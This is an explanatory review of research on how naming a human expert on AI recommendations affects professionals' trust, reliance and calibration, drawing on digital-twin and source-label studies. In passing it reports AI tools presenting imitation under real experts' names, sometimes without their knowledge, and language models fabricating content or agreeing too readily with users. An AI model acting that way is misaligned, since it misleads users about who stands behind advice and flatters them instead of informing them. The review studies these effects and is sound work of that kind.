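# How knowing which human expert AI advice came from affects professionals' trust in it

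## Trust, reliance and the ways an expert's name is attached to AI advice

Many professionals now use software that provides AI recommendations, which are suggestions from an AI system that they may accept, change or reject. The software often includes information about who or what produced a suggestion. This information is called source attribution, whether or not it is true. It is called named-expert attribution when it identifies a particular person rather than "an expert" or "a radiologist".

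For example, a teacher planning a lesson on fractions might use a tool that suggests pupils place 1/3 and 1/4 on a number line before they learn a rule for comparing them. The tool could label this suggestion "AI-generated", label it "from an expert teacher", or show the name of a real maths educator whose books she owns. The suggestion is equally good in each case because the wording is the same. The label changes only what the teacher believes about the suggestion and, perhaps, how she teaches the lesson.

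### What the name could mean

A developer could attach the educator's name to the advice for any of five reasons, and how much the advice the teacher gets reflects her judgement depends greatly on the reason.

The named expert may have written the advice, which is the plainest reading and probably the one most users assume. Even then, users don't know when she wrote it, what sort of class she had in mind or whether she would give the same advice today.

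The AI may instead have retrieved or quoted something the expert wrote. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes a real planning tool for UK teachers that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for material similar to the request and adds it to the language model's input before the model answers. According to Oak National Academy, subject-specialist teachers created and reviewed the stored lessons, and Aila can base a new plan on one specific lesson. But Aila falls back on the general language model when a topic lies outside the national curriculum, and Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* mention that it also draws on that model alongside the teachers' material. A finished plan can therefore mix sentences that can be traced to a teacher with others that cannot. If a tool like this put one person's name at the top of the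 page, the user could not tell which parts came from that person, or whether the software had picked a passage that suited the class. The user would need provenance, a traceable record of where each part came from.

If the educator only reviewed the advice, how much her name means depends on what she reviewed, how closely, and whether she could stop a bad suggestion from going out. She may have read this particular suggestion, a sample of fifty others, or just the lesson behind it. She may have worked through the examples or skimmed them. If she approved a template last year, her approval doesn't cover what the model writes into it today.

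The developer may have trained the AI on her work. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and one author's books are normally a very small part of the text used. Training doesn't link individual sentences of output to particular authors, or prevent the output from contradicting her. Further training on her writing alone would make the output reflect her habits more, but the user still couldn't tell whether her work had any bearing on the number line.

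Finally, the AI may be imitating the expert because somebody instructed it to comment as she would. The writing tool Grammarly offered feedback under real people's names in roughly this way. It is uncertain how closely such output matches what she would really say, and her voice is easier to copy than her judgement. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) distinguish the style of advice from the label above it, because software can reproduce a professional manner without the expertise, review or accountability that a label may imply. The expert doesn't have to do anything for an AI to imitate her, and she may not know it is happening.

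Users could also read "From an expert teacher" in any of the five ways, and it gives them nobody to look up or ask.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as applying to situations that are uncertain and in which the person is vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something. A teacher hardly needs to trust a tool about a sum they can check in two seconds, but has more need to trust it about whether an unfamiliar teaching sequence will confuse thirty children.

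Reliance is what a person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by whether, or how far, the person's decision follows the advice. Uptake is a cruder measure, the share of suggestions that users adopt, whether or not the suggestions are right. It is the easiest to collect because any software can log clicks on an "accept" button. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision.

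Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts or follows advice and how reliable the advice is. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found several competing definitions of appropriate trust, a term often used interchangeably with "calibrated trust" or "appropriate reliance". Their review also describes warranted trust, which is caused by the adviser's trustworthiness. This distinction is especially useful when advice carries an expert's name. A teacher might trust a tool exactly as much as it deserves, but only because she admires the person whose name is on it. Her trust would then be at the right level by luck, and it would not fall if the tool got worse but kept the name.

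Algorithm aversion is the mistake of giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, which examined the narrower question of how people treat an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers went on to cite the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Companies seem to expect such a dislike. Logg and colleagues give the example of Stitch Fix, a clothing service that chose clothes using both algorithms and human judgement and put a stylist's personal note in every box.

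Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The standard definition, repeated in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user follows a bad instruction, as when the teacher copies out a wrong answer key. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the teacher doesn't realise that her pupils have never seen a number line. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes a similar risk in marking. When a detector reports "AI content: 87%", such a precise figure may anchor the teacher's view of an essay before she has assessed it in detail.

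Putting a person's name on AI advice could plausibly weaken algorithm aversion, but it could also make checking the advice feel unnecessary, or even a little rude. If a teacher doesn't check an AI-generated answer key because she believes a person wrote it, she is deferring to a person, which isn't strictly automation bias, but any errors still reach her pupils.

### Why ratings and behaviour can diverge

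Trust ratings often don't predict reliance, and Lee and See explain why. Beliefs about an adviser shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence can both prevent that last step. A teacher may trust the tool but have no time to open it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. She may also doubt the tool but use its plan at eleven at night because she has no other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. It also notes that agreeing with a system's conclusion can make people less careful about its reasoning.

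Ease of asking also matters. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study with students, distinguishes an adviser's credibility from how hard it is, socially, to approach them. A student can consider a teaching assistant the better source and still ask a chatbot, because asking a person is socially harder. Raising the human expert's credibility would not make asking easier. For professionals, an AI tool with a respected expert's name on it might combine the expert's credibility with the chatbot's convenience, which is presumably part of the commercial appeal.

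People can also sincerely endorse advice and then not take it. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work on how attached people are to their intuitive answers, even when they recognise that another answer is more likely to be correct. Ratings are harder to interpret when the source is named, because a teacher who gives the plan six out of seven may be rating the educator rather than the plan.

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily research papers confuse measures of trust with measures of reliance. They compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often participants followed the machine's prediction, while the other used a survey scale. Their results could disagree completely without either being wrong. Researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will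 rely on a system, and those who record only behaviour may infer trust that isn't there.

### Weight on advice

Behaviour is also hard to measure. If the teacher accepts the number-line suggestion, she may have already been planning to use a number line. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to simply counting how often people accept advice. The usual remedy is a judge-advisor design, in which the participant commits to a first answer, sees the advice, and then answers again.

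When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the teacher expects 60% of her class to pass a quiz. The tool predicts 80%, and she revises her estimate to 70%. Her weight on advice is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

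*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) connects this number to how good the person thinks the adviser is. If people average two estimates according to their precision (roughly, how close each tends to be to the truth), then a weight of *w* means they treat the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own first guess. At a weight of 0.5 they treat the two as equally precise, and at 0.75 they treat the advice as three times as precise. So if the educator's name moved the teacher from 0.5 to 0.75, she would be treating the same prediction as three times as precise as before.

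The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. With a first estimate of 60 and advice of 61, a final answer of 63 gives a weight of 3, and a final answer of 58 gives −2. Logg and colleagues follow the common practice of trimming such values to the range from 0 to 1. A more serious weakness is that the formula leaves out the true answer, so the weight doesn't measure whether the advice improved the estimate. If 62% of the class passes, the teacher's move from 60 to 70 made her estimate worse, but her weight on advice is still 0.5. The right weight also depends on the adviser. Averaging equally is generally sensible when the adviser is one randomly chosen peer, but a specialist may deserve more weight.

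### Higher uptake is not better calibration

The same problem affects uptake when people accept or reject suggestions. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of users sees them without a name, and a parallel group sees them with an expert's name attached.

| | No name | Expert's name |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 15 | 19 |
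| Uptake (of 100) | 91 | 98 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 80 |

With the expert's name attached, uptake rises from 91 to 98 of the 100 suggestions. Under-reliance falls from four cases to one, but over-reliance rises from 15 to 19, so correct decisions drop from 81 (76 + 5) to 80 (79 + 1). Accepting every suggestion would also produce 80 correct decisions, so the users' own judgement adds nothing to accuracy when the name is attached. Without the name, users follow 95% of right suggestions and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. With it, they follow about 99% and 95%, a gap of about four points. Attaching the name therefore removes most of what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability.

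This arithmetic assumes that users who reject a wrong suggestion then make the right decision, but often they will make a mistake of their own instead. If they get only half of those cases right, the totals become 78.5 without the name and 79.5 with it, so the name helps. The break-even point is 75%, still assuming that rejecting a right suggestion always produces a wrong decision. Whether extra uptake is good or bad therefore depends partly on how competent users are without the tool, and professionals may differ from the general public in that respect.

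Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, would not say a user over-relied on an AI just because its advice turned out wrong. Following it was reasonable if, given everything she could see, the AI was more likely to be right than she was. They look only at cases where the user's own answer differs from the AI's, and measure how often she follows the AI. Then they compare her with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best cases for it. They call her loss relative to this decision-maker "discrimination loss", and any further loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss".

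A simplified version, which compares users with someone who picks perfectly, fits the invented example. Without the name, users fall 19 decisions short of a perfect 100, 8 because they pick poorly and 11 because they accept too much advice. With the name, they fall 20 short, 2 because they pick poorly and 18 because they accept too much. The totals barely differ, but with the name, almost all of the shortfall comes from accepting too much advice.

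### An ideal experiment

To measure the effect of naming an expert, researchers would show professionals the same suggestions under four conditions: no source, "AI-generated", an unnamed expert and a named expert. Each condition would include both right and wrong suggestions, because over-reliance cannot be detected when all the advice is right. Comparing the unnamed expert with the AI label would show the effect of claiming human expertise, and comparing the named expert with the unnamed one would show the effect of adding a name.

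The advice would have to be worded identically throughout, because otherwise the effect of an expert's style could be mistaken for the effect of the expert's label. Participants would decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and would rate their trust separately. The experiment would need several names that participants recognise, so that the result doesn't depend on one well-known person, and it would have to tell participants whether the expert wrote, reviewed or only inspired the advice. Getting the experts' consent to put their names on some bad advice may be the hardest part.

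Most importantly, participants should be working professionals making decisions in their own field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar, and 20 of these used lay people or crowd workers. No published randomised experiment appears to have shown professionals identical AI suggestions with and without a real expert's name.

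## When an expert's name is good evidence that AI advice is sound

An expert's name is evidence of the quality of AI advice only if the two are connected, and they aren't if a developer can put the name on any output at all. The strength of the connection depends on how often the expert is right, how often the AI's output matches what she would say, and how good the output is when it doesn't match.

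### The arithmetic of a name

Suppose the expert is right with probability *p*. The AI reports her view faithfully with probability *f*, which is its fidelity. When it fails to do so, its output is still right with probability *q*. The chance that advice under her name is right is then

reliability = *f*·*p* + (1 − *f*)·*q*

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and an AI reports her faithfully 60% of the time (*f* = 0.6). If the unfaithful outputs are right 75% of the time, the AI's reliability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84. If they are right only half the time, its reliability falls to 0.74, slightly below that of an AI with no expert's name attached that is right 75% of the time.

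| Fidelity (*f*) | Reliability if *q* = 0.75 | Reliability if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 0.620 |
| 0.6 | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.860 |

When *q* equals the accuracy of the ordinary, unnamed AI, imitating the expert raises accuracy by *f* × (*p* − *q*), or fidelity times the expert's advantage over the AI. Here that is 0.6 × 0.15, or nine percentage points. Accuracy stays the same if the expert is only as accurate as the AI, and falls if she is less accurate. An AI that is right 95% of the time on its own would fall to 92% if, on six questions out of ten, it reported the answer of an expert who is right 90% of the time.

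*q* could also be lower than the AI's ordinary accuracy. A model told to answer as a particular person has to respond even to questions on which she has never expressed a view, and it may give an answer that sounds like her instead of the best one available.

Strictly, *p* in the formula should be the expert's accuracy on the questions where the AI reports her faithfully. Those are probably the questions she has written about most, and they may be easier than the ones professionals seek advice on. Her overall record could then be a poor guide to the quality of the advice they need.

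Users rarely know *f*. A teacher who assumes perfect fidelity expects the advice to be right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 84% in one example and 74% in the other. She can't tell from a single suggestion which case she is in.

Real review by the expert works differently, because her name then appears only on advice she has approved. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and she blocks 80% of its wrong suggestions but also mistakenly blocks 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 675 right ones and 50 wrong ones reach the user, so about 93% of those are right. Although the expert wrote none of this advice, it is more reliable than anything in the table.

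### Where the expert's own authority runs out

Even if the tool reproduces the expert's advice perfectly, *p* changes with the question. A maths educator may be right nine times out of ten about fractions but no better than her colleagues about teaching children to read. In person she would probably say so, but a tool with her name on it may answer both questions with equal confidence.

Advice can also become outdated. An educator may have changed her mind about how to teach fractions since writing the books a tool draws on, and the tool could still present her old view as her current one.

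The expert also never saw this class or this patient. In person, she might ask whether the children had used a number line before, and the answer might change her advice.

Some systems could make these limits easier to see. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a tool for preserving the knowledge of energy-industry engineers before they retire. Interviewers would record the engineers explaining past decisions and thinking aloud as they work through problems. Software would split the recordings into separate items, such as a rule of thumb or the signs of a fault, and the engineer would check each item before it was stored. Every item would be labeled with its capture date and field, and every answer would cite the items behind it. A user could then see that a rule was twelve years old or came from a different kind of plant, but she would still have to decide whether it applied to her equipment.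 Cervera expects accuracy of 78% to 85% on factual claims before the engineers' checks, but has not tested the system.

Another problem is that when competent experts disagree, there may be no agreed answer for *p* to measure. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the choices of 25 physicians on 50 clinical cases. Pairs of physicians chose the same action in 38% to 82% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.244. The study attributes this to real disagreement about values. A user therefore can't infer what the profession would recommend from one respected doctor's name, though she may learn whose priorities the advice reflects.

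*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do professional work, distinguishes professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgement the system represents. Two analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions because they accept different trade-offs. An AI could represent one of them perfectly and pass on her mistakes, or represent her badly and still give sound advice.

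### Three explanations for one odd answer

Even if a user knew a tool's average fidelity, she would still have to decide what to do with each suggestion. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) examine that decision for "twin agents", which are AI agents that represent a real colleague's knowledge, perspective and way of communicating while the colleague is unavailable.

Suppose the maths educator works at the teacher's own school, and her agent recommends teaching the rule for comparing fractions before using a number line. The teacher is surprised because she thought her colleague believed the opposite. Andersson and Elmqvist offer three explanations. The agent's model of the educator may be incomplete or wrong (a schema gap). The teacher may not know what her colleague thinks about this (an epistemic gap). Or the language model may have malfunctioned, for instance by making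 something up or agreeing too readily with the user (a model artifact). All three would produce the same message, and the teacher has no reliable way to tell them apart.

A schema gap and a model artifact both reduce *f* in the formula. With an epistemic gap, the output is faithful and the teacher is mistaken about her colleague. Whether the output surprises her or matches her expectations is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent has represented that colleague accurately.

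Andersson and Elmqvist also argue that users can't learn from experience which cases a twin agent gets wrong. Users of an ordinary AI tool can gradually learn this because they find out the right answers later. But a twin agent's characteristic error is to misrepresent a person, and colleagues have no independent access to that person's views.

This argument seems too strong when the teacher and the educator share an office, since the teacher can ask the educator directly. The teacher will also find out whether the lesson worked, which is evidence about the advice's reliability but not its fidelity. The argument applies better to a tool that uses the name of a famous author the teacher will never meet.

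Andersson and Elmqvist's argument is conceptual and involved no participants. It came from planning a simulated workplace, in what they describe as "engineering and design conversations, not empirical findings". They don't know how often colleagues would doubt such an agent, or which explanation would usually be correct.

Their main remedy is to trace claims to documents the expert wrote. If the agent can cite the educator's scheme of work, the teacher can read the passage and judge whether it supports the suggestion. The interface should also show whether the agent is repeating something the educator said or inferring their view. Because doubting a colleague's agent can feel like doubting the colleague, they also want an easy way to send the question to the colleague directly.

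Tracing advice to an educator works only where a document exists. It confirms what the educator wrote, but the advice may be out of date or meant for another class. Still, it would give the teacher something to check, which a name alone does not.

### Sounding like the person

Several research groups have tried to measure how closely models match real individuals. In many of their tests, people try to tell the person from the model, and how well they do depends heavily on style.

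*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, a version of Turing's imitation game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with someone they know and someone impersonating that person, then has to pick the real one. To prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", the players discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

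The researchers first tested human impersonators in ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If people struggle to recognise a friend in this setting, an AI that fools them has given only modest evidence that it resembles the friend.

The team then built an AI impersonator of the lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and could search 434,085 messages from about ten years of his life. It also had his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

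Interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with a man's friend to impersonate him, and chose the man himself in 13 of 20 rounds when he competed with the AI. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and both concern only one man, so they can't show that the AI is more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he is.

The friends' comments are more informative. Several thought the AI overdid his style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One friend called the AI incompetent, got no reaction, and said the real man "would've pushed back". The AI also rarely used facts about his life, even when the archive contained relevant ones. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may partly explain this. But one of the main reasons to consult a specialist is her readiness to object to a bad plan, so a copy without it would lack something important.

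How well judges know a person affects whether they can tell that person's replies from a simulation's. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They put 60 prompts to the volunteer and to several simulations, all based on a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Judges then ranked the replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven acquaintances, all friends of the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the real replies first most often. Five strangers, given only a short profile, did not, and they significantly preferred one of the simulations to the real person.

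*IMPersona* (2025) found that its best system convinced judges it was the person it imitated in 44% of tests, compared with 25% for the best model that relied on prompting alone. The system combined further training on the person's messages with a memory of their life. Models trained on only 500 examples could outdo the best prompted ones.

An older test is closer to the subject of expert advice because the model imitated an expert answering questions in his own field. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model to each question, without selecting the best, and asked participants to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51%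 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the roughly 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

Professionals who use a tool with a well-known specialist's name on it have usually read some of the specialist's work but never met her. That puts them somewhere between the strangers and the acquaintances, and even readers who knew Dennett's philosophy very well were wrong about half the time when they tried to tell his answers from a model's. A professional's sense that the advice "sounds just like" the specialist is therefore poor evidence that the specialist would give it.

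Guo, Zhu and colleagues also found that training the model further on the volunteer's messages helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, while retrieving old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the trained model replied in the right style but with generic tastes, while the retrieval system named a specific film series in a less characteristic voice. Combining the techniques worked best. Adding older messages improved scores on automatic measures of similarity up to about eight years back, after which the scores levelled off and declined slightly.

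### Judging as the person would

Whether AI advice should carry an expert's name depends more on whether the expert would have reached the same conclusion than on whether the advice sounds like them. The largest relevant tests involve digital twins, models that researchers build from one person's answers to predict that person's answers to new questions. The participants were members of the public answering surveys, not giving professional advice.

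People don't always give the same answers when they take the same questions again, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions. Twins built from it are about 72% accurate, or 88% after the adjustment, which an advertiser could easily describe as 88% faithful.

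Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and compared 1,784 people with their twins. Accuracy means closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a generic version of the model, given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged about 0.20. The twins' answers were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented.

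A model can score well on this measure without capturing anything specific to an individual expert. Suppose maths educators rate "use a number line before teaching the rule" at 60 out of 100 on average, and one educator rates it at 85. A model that predicts 60 for everybody is 25 points off for her, so it scores 0.75, even though it misses how her view differs from her colleagues'.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that this happens in practice. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question, the person's general tendency to answer high or low, their stable view on that question, and noise. In Twin-2K-500, where people answered some questions twice, stable views on individual questions accounted for 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies for 6.4%, and noise for the rest. The language model recovered about a tenth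 of people's stable question-specific views, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

Predicting the average answer beat the language models in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. Richer descriptions of the person helped only a little. Training models further on human answers made them worse at recovering question-specific views in both cases tested, although that training used many people's answers rather than one expert's books. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that low average error in predicting personality scores from people's writing was not evidence that a model had captured the individual.

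The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The original version of the study reported that simulations based on the interviews matched participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not tell how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

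The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removes survey questions that substantially overlap with the interview. Given the interview and other survey answers, the simulations picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The simulations therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency. Their answers also matched the real person's more often than they matched a generic simulation's, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

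A model seems to represent someone fairly well when its material about them bears on the question, and to fall back on what people in general would say when it doesn't. That would explain why these studies appear to disagree. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recovered far more of people's individual views on questions about policy support than on other questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise treats a twin's ability to stand in for people as something to establish separately for each quantity of interest. The same should hold for *f*. An AI version of an educator who has written three books on fractions could be faithful to her views on fractions but close to generic about homework.

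That would make the name least informative on unusual questions, which are often the ones where people most want an expert. The advice might not be bad, though. If unfaithful output resembles the model's ordinary output, *q* is close to the accuracy of an unnamed AI, as in the 0.84 example. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to give correct answers to factual questions that the real people got wrong, so an unfaithful twin can be better informed than the person it imitates.

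What people say about themselves may also be a weak guide to what they do. Park and colleagues had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In these games, simulations based on the participants' interviews and surveys were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulations had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. When people repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. An educator's stated principles might also fail to predict what she would do with a restless class and ten minutes left, though no one has tested that.

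*Work Agents* proposes a more relevant test, in which the expert and her twin decide the same new cases from comparable information. The work of Ahn and colleagues suggests two additions. The twin should match the expert's decisions more closely than a prediction of what a typical specialist would say, and the expert should decide some of the cases again a few weeks later to measure her own consistency. A company selling advice under an educator's name could run this test with fifty lesson plans and a few days of her time, then print the result next to her name.

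## Experiments that change the stated author or the author's credentials

A company that printed a fidelity score beside an educator's name still wouldn't know how the name affects the teachers who read it. The ideal experiment described earlier would show this, but nobody appears to have run it. Such a study could have escaped notice, because research on source labels is scattered across medicine, marketing, education and computer science. The closest studies all lack something important.

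### The nearest things to a direct test

Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Wade Test*, trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked the firm's employees to tell its answers from the chief executive's own. They were right 59% of the time, a little better than guessing. They found an answer less helpful when they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. But they may have believed an AI wrote an answer because they found it unhelpful. A second study, with a general audience, addressed this by labelling the answers, which were a mix of chief executives' public statements and AI imitations. Participants rated the answers labelled as AI less helpful, whatever their real source.

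These studies used an AI that imitates one real, familiar person, which is very close to the case of interest. But they compared a person with an AI, while a company selling a named expert's AI needs to know whether the AI does better with the name than without it. A chief executive also has power over employees' jobs, so they may value her words for reasons other than expertise.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, put a famous writer's name on AI-written text, though the text was fiction. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 retell the incident in the same 30 styles. Participants saw pairs of passages and picked the one that better matched the style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct authors' names, and a third saw the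 names swapped.

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the 556 human participants chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels thus changed their choices by 13.7 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this was due to Queneau's fame, because the experiment compared him only with a machine, not with an anonymous human writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a bias of similar size, but only AI models acted as judges in those repeats. AI models are a poor substitute for people here, because in the main experiment the labels changed the choices of 13 models by 34.3 points, two and a half times the effect on people.

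Unlike these two studies, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested professionals on a task from their own field, although the names it used were invented. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the researchers recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance from the United States, Canada and the European Union. The 813 in the final analysis had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

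On average, the stated author made no significant difference to how well managers found the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors and penalises false alarms, managers averaged 0.48 for drafts credited to the AI tool, and crediting Alex changed this by about 0.001. The stated author did seem to affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. They scored 0.44 for drafts credited to the AI tool and about 0.07 lower for drafts credited to ALEX-3. Their requests for a further review, which cost them money if it was unnecessary, rose from 50% to about 72%. But only 23% of the managers surveyed worked in such organisations, which would leave about 60 people in each condition, so the result needs repeating.

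The null result for Alex shows that crediting a person doesn't automatically make professionals check less. But Alex was a recent hire who reported to the manager. Managers expect to correct a new subordinate's work and might treat a leading authority's work very differently.

### What psychology predicts

Research on persuasion suggests that a respected name would change how people receive advice. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles credited to sources they considered either trustworthy or untrustworthy. For example, an article on whether an atomic submarine was feasible was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students changed their opinions more when they trusted the source, although they learned about as many facts either way. Four weeks later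 the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. Such forgetting would not affect professionals who act on advice immediately.

On this account, a name works like extra evidence. It should make people more willing to accept any advice that carries it, so it helps only if that advice is better.

Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) distinguishes between working through a message's arguments and relying on a shortcut, such as "experts are usually right". In its experiments, students who thought the topic would matter to them later responded mainly to the arguments, while students with less at stake responded more to how likeable the speaker was. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) explains that people rely more on shortcuts when a task is demanding, or when they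 lack the motivation or mental capacity to think it through. This leads to a more worrying prediction, that a teacher planning tomorrow's lesson late at night may rely more on such shortcuts.

If professionals rely on an expert's name instead of checking the advice, this should do harm mostly when the advice is wrong, because they then accept errors only because they didn't check. Correct advice would usually have passed the check anyway.

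A third possibility is that users don't believe the name. A teacher may reasonably doubt that a famous educator wrote a lesson plan that appeared seconds after she asked for it. She might then ignore the name, or distrust the plan's content because she thinks the company misled her about who wrote it.

These accounts predict different patterns, which is another reason for an experiment to include wrong advice. If names work as evidence, naming the expert should make people follow right and wrong advice more often, by roughly similar amounts. If names replace checking, the increase should be mostly for wrong advice. If people don't believe the names, they shouldn't follow either kind more often, and might follow both less.

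A name might also affect whether people use advice at all, without affecting how much they change their answer when they do. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which reports experiments with more than 1,100 crowdworkers, found support for the idea that people first decide whether to let advice change their answer and then decide how much to change it. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI influenced the first decision but made little difference to the second. A key factor was whether people already thought that kind of adviser suited the task. An average weight on advice combines the two decisions, so a name could raise the average just by making people ignore the advice less often.

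### An expert label on financial advice

Experts tend to write differently from chatbots, so an experiment that compares real advice from each can't separate the effect of the label from that of the writing style. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the label and the style independently. Their later paper, *Trustworthy FinAInce*, analyses the same 285 US adults, so the two papers should count as one experiment.

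The researchers wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off a credit card or buying travel insurance. ChatGPT produced a neutral, analytical answer to each. The researchers then rewrote each answer twice, once in the measured style of a professional planner and once in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Three annotators who didn't know which style was intended identified it correctly 91.7% of the time.

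Each participant read four pieces of advice and rated them on ten seven-point scales. One group of 100 saw the correct labels ("AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum"), 92 people saw no labels, and 93 saw wrong ones.

Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of the ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one). The group that saw no labels preferred the planner's style on eight scales, with the largest difference, 0.60, in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Much of the preference for expert advice therefore came from how experts write.

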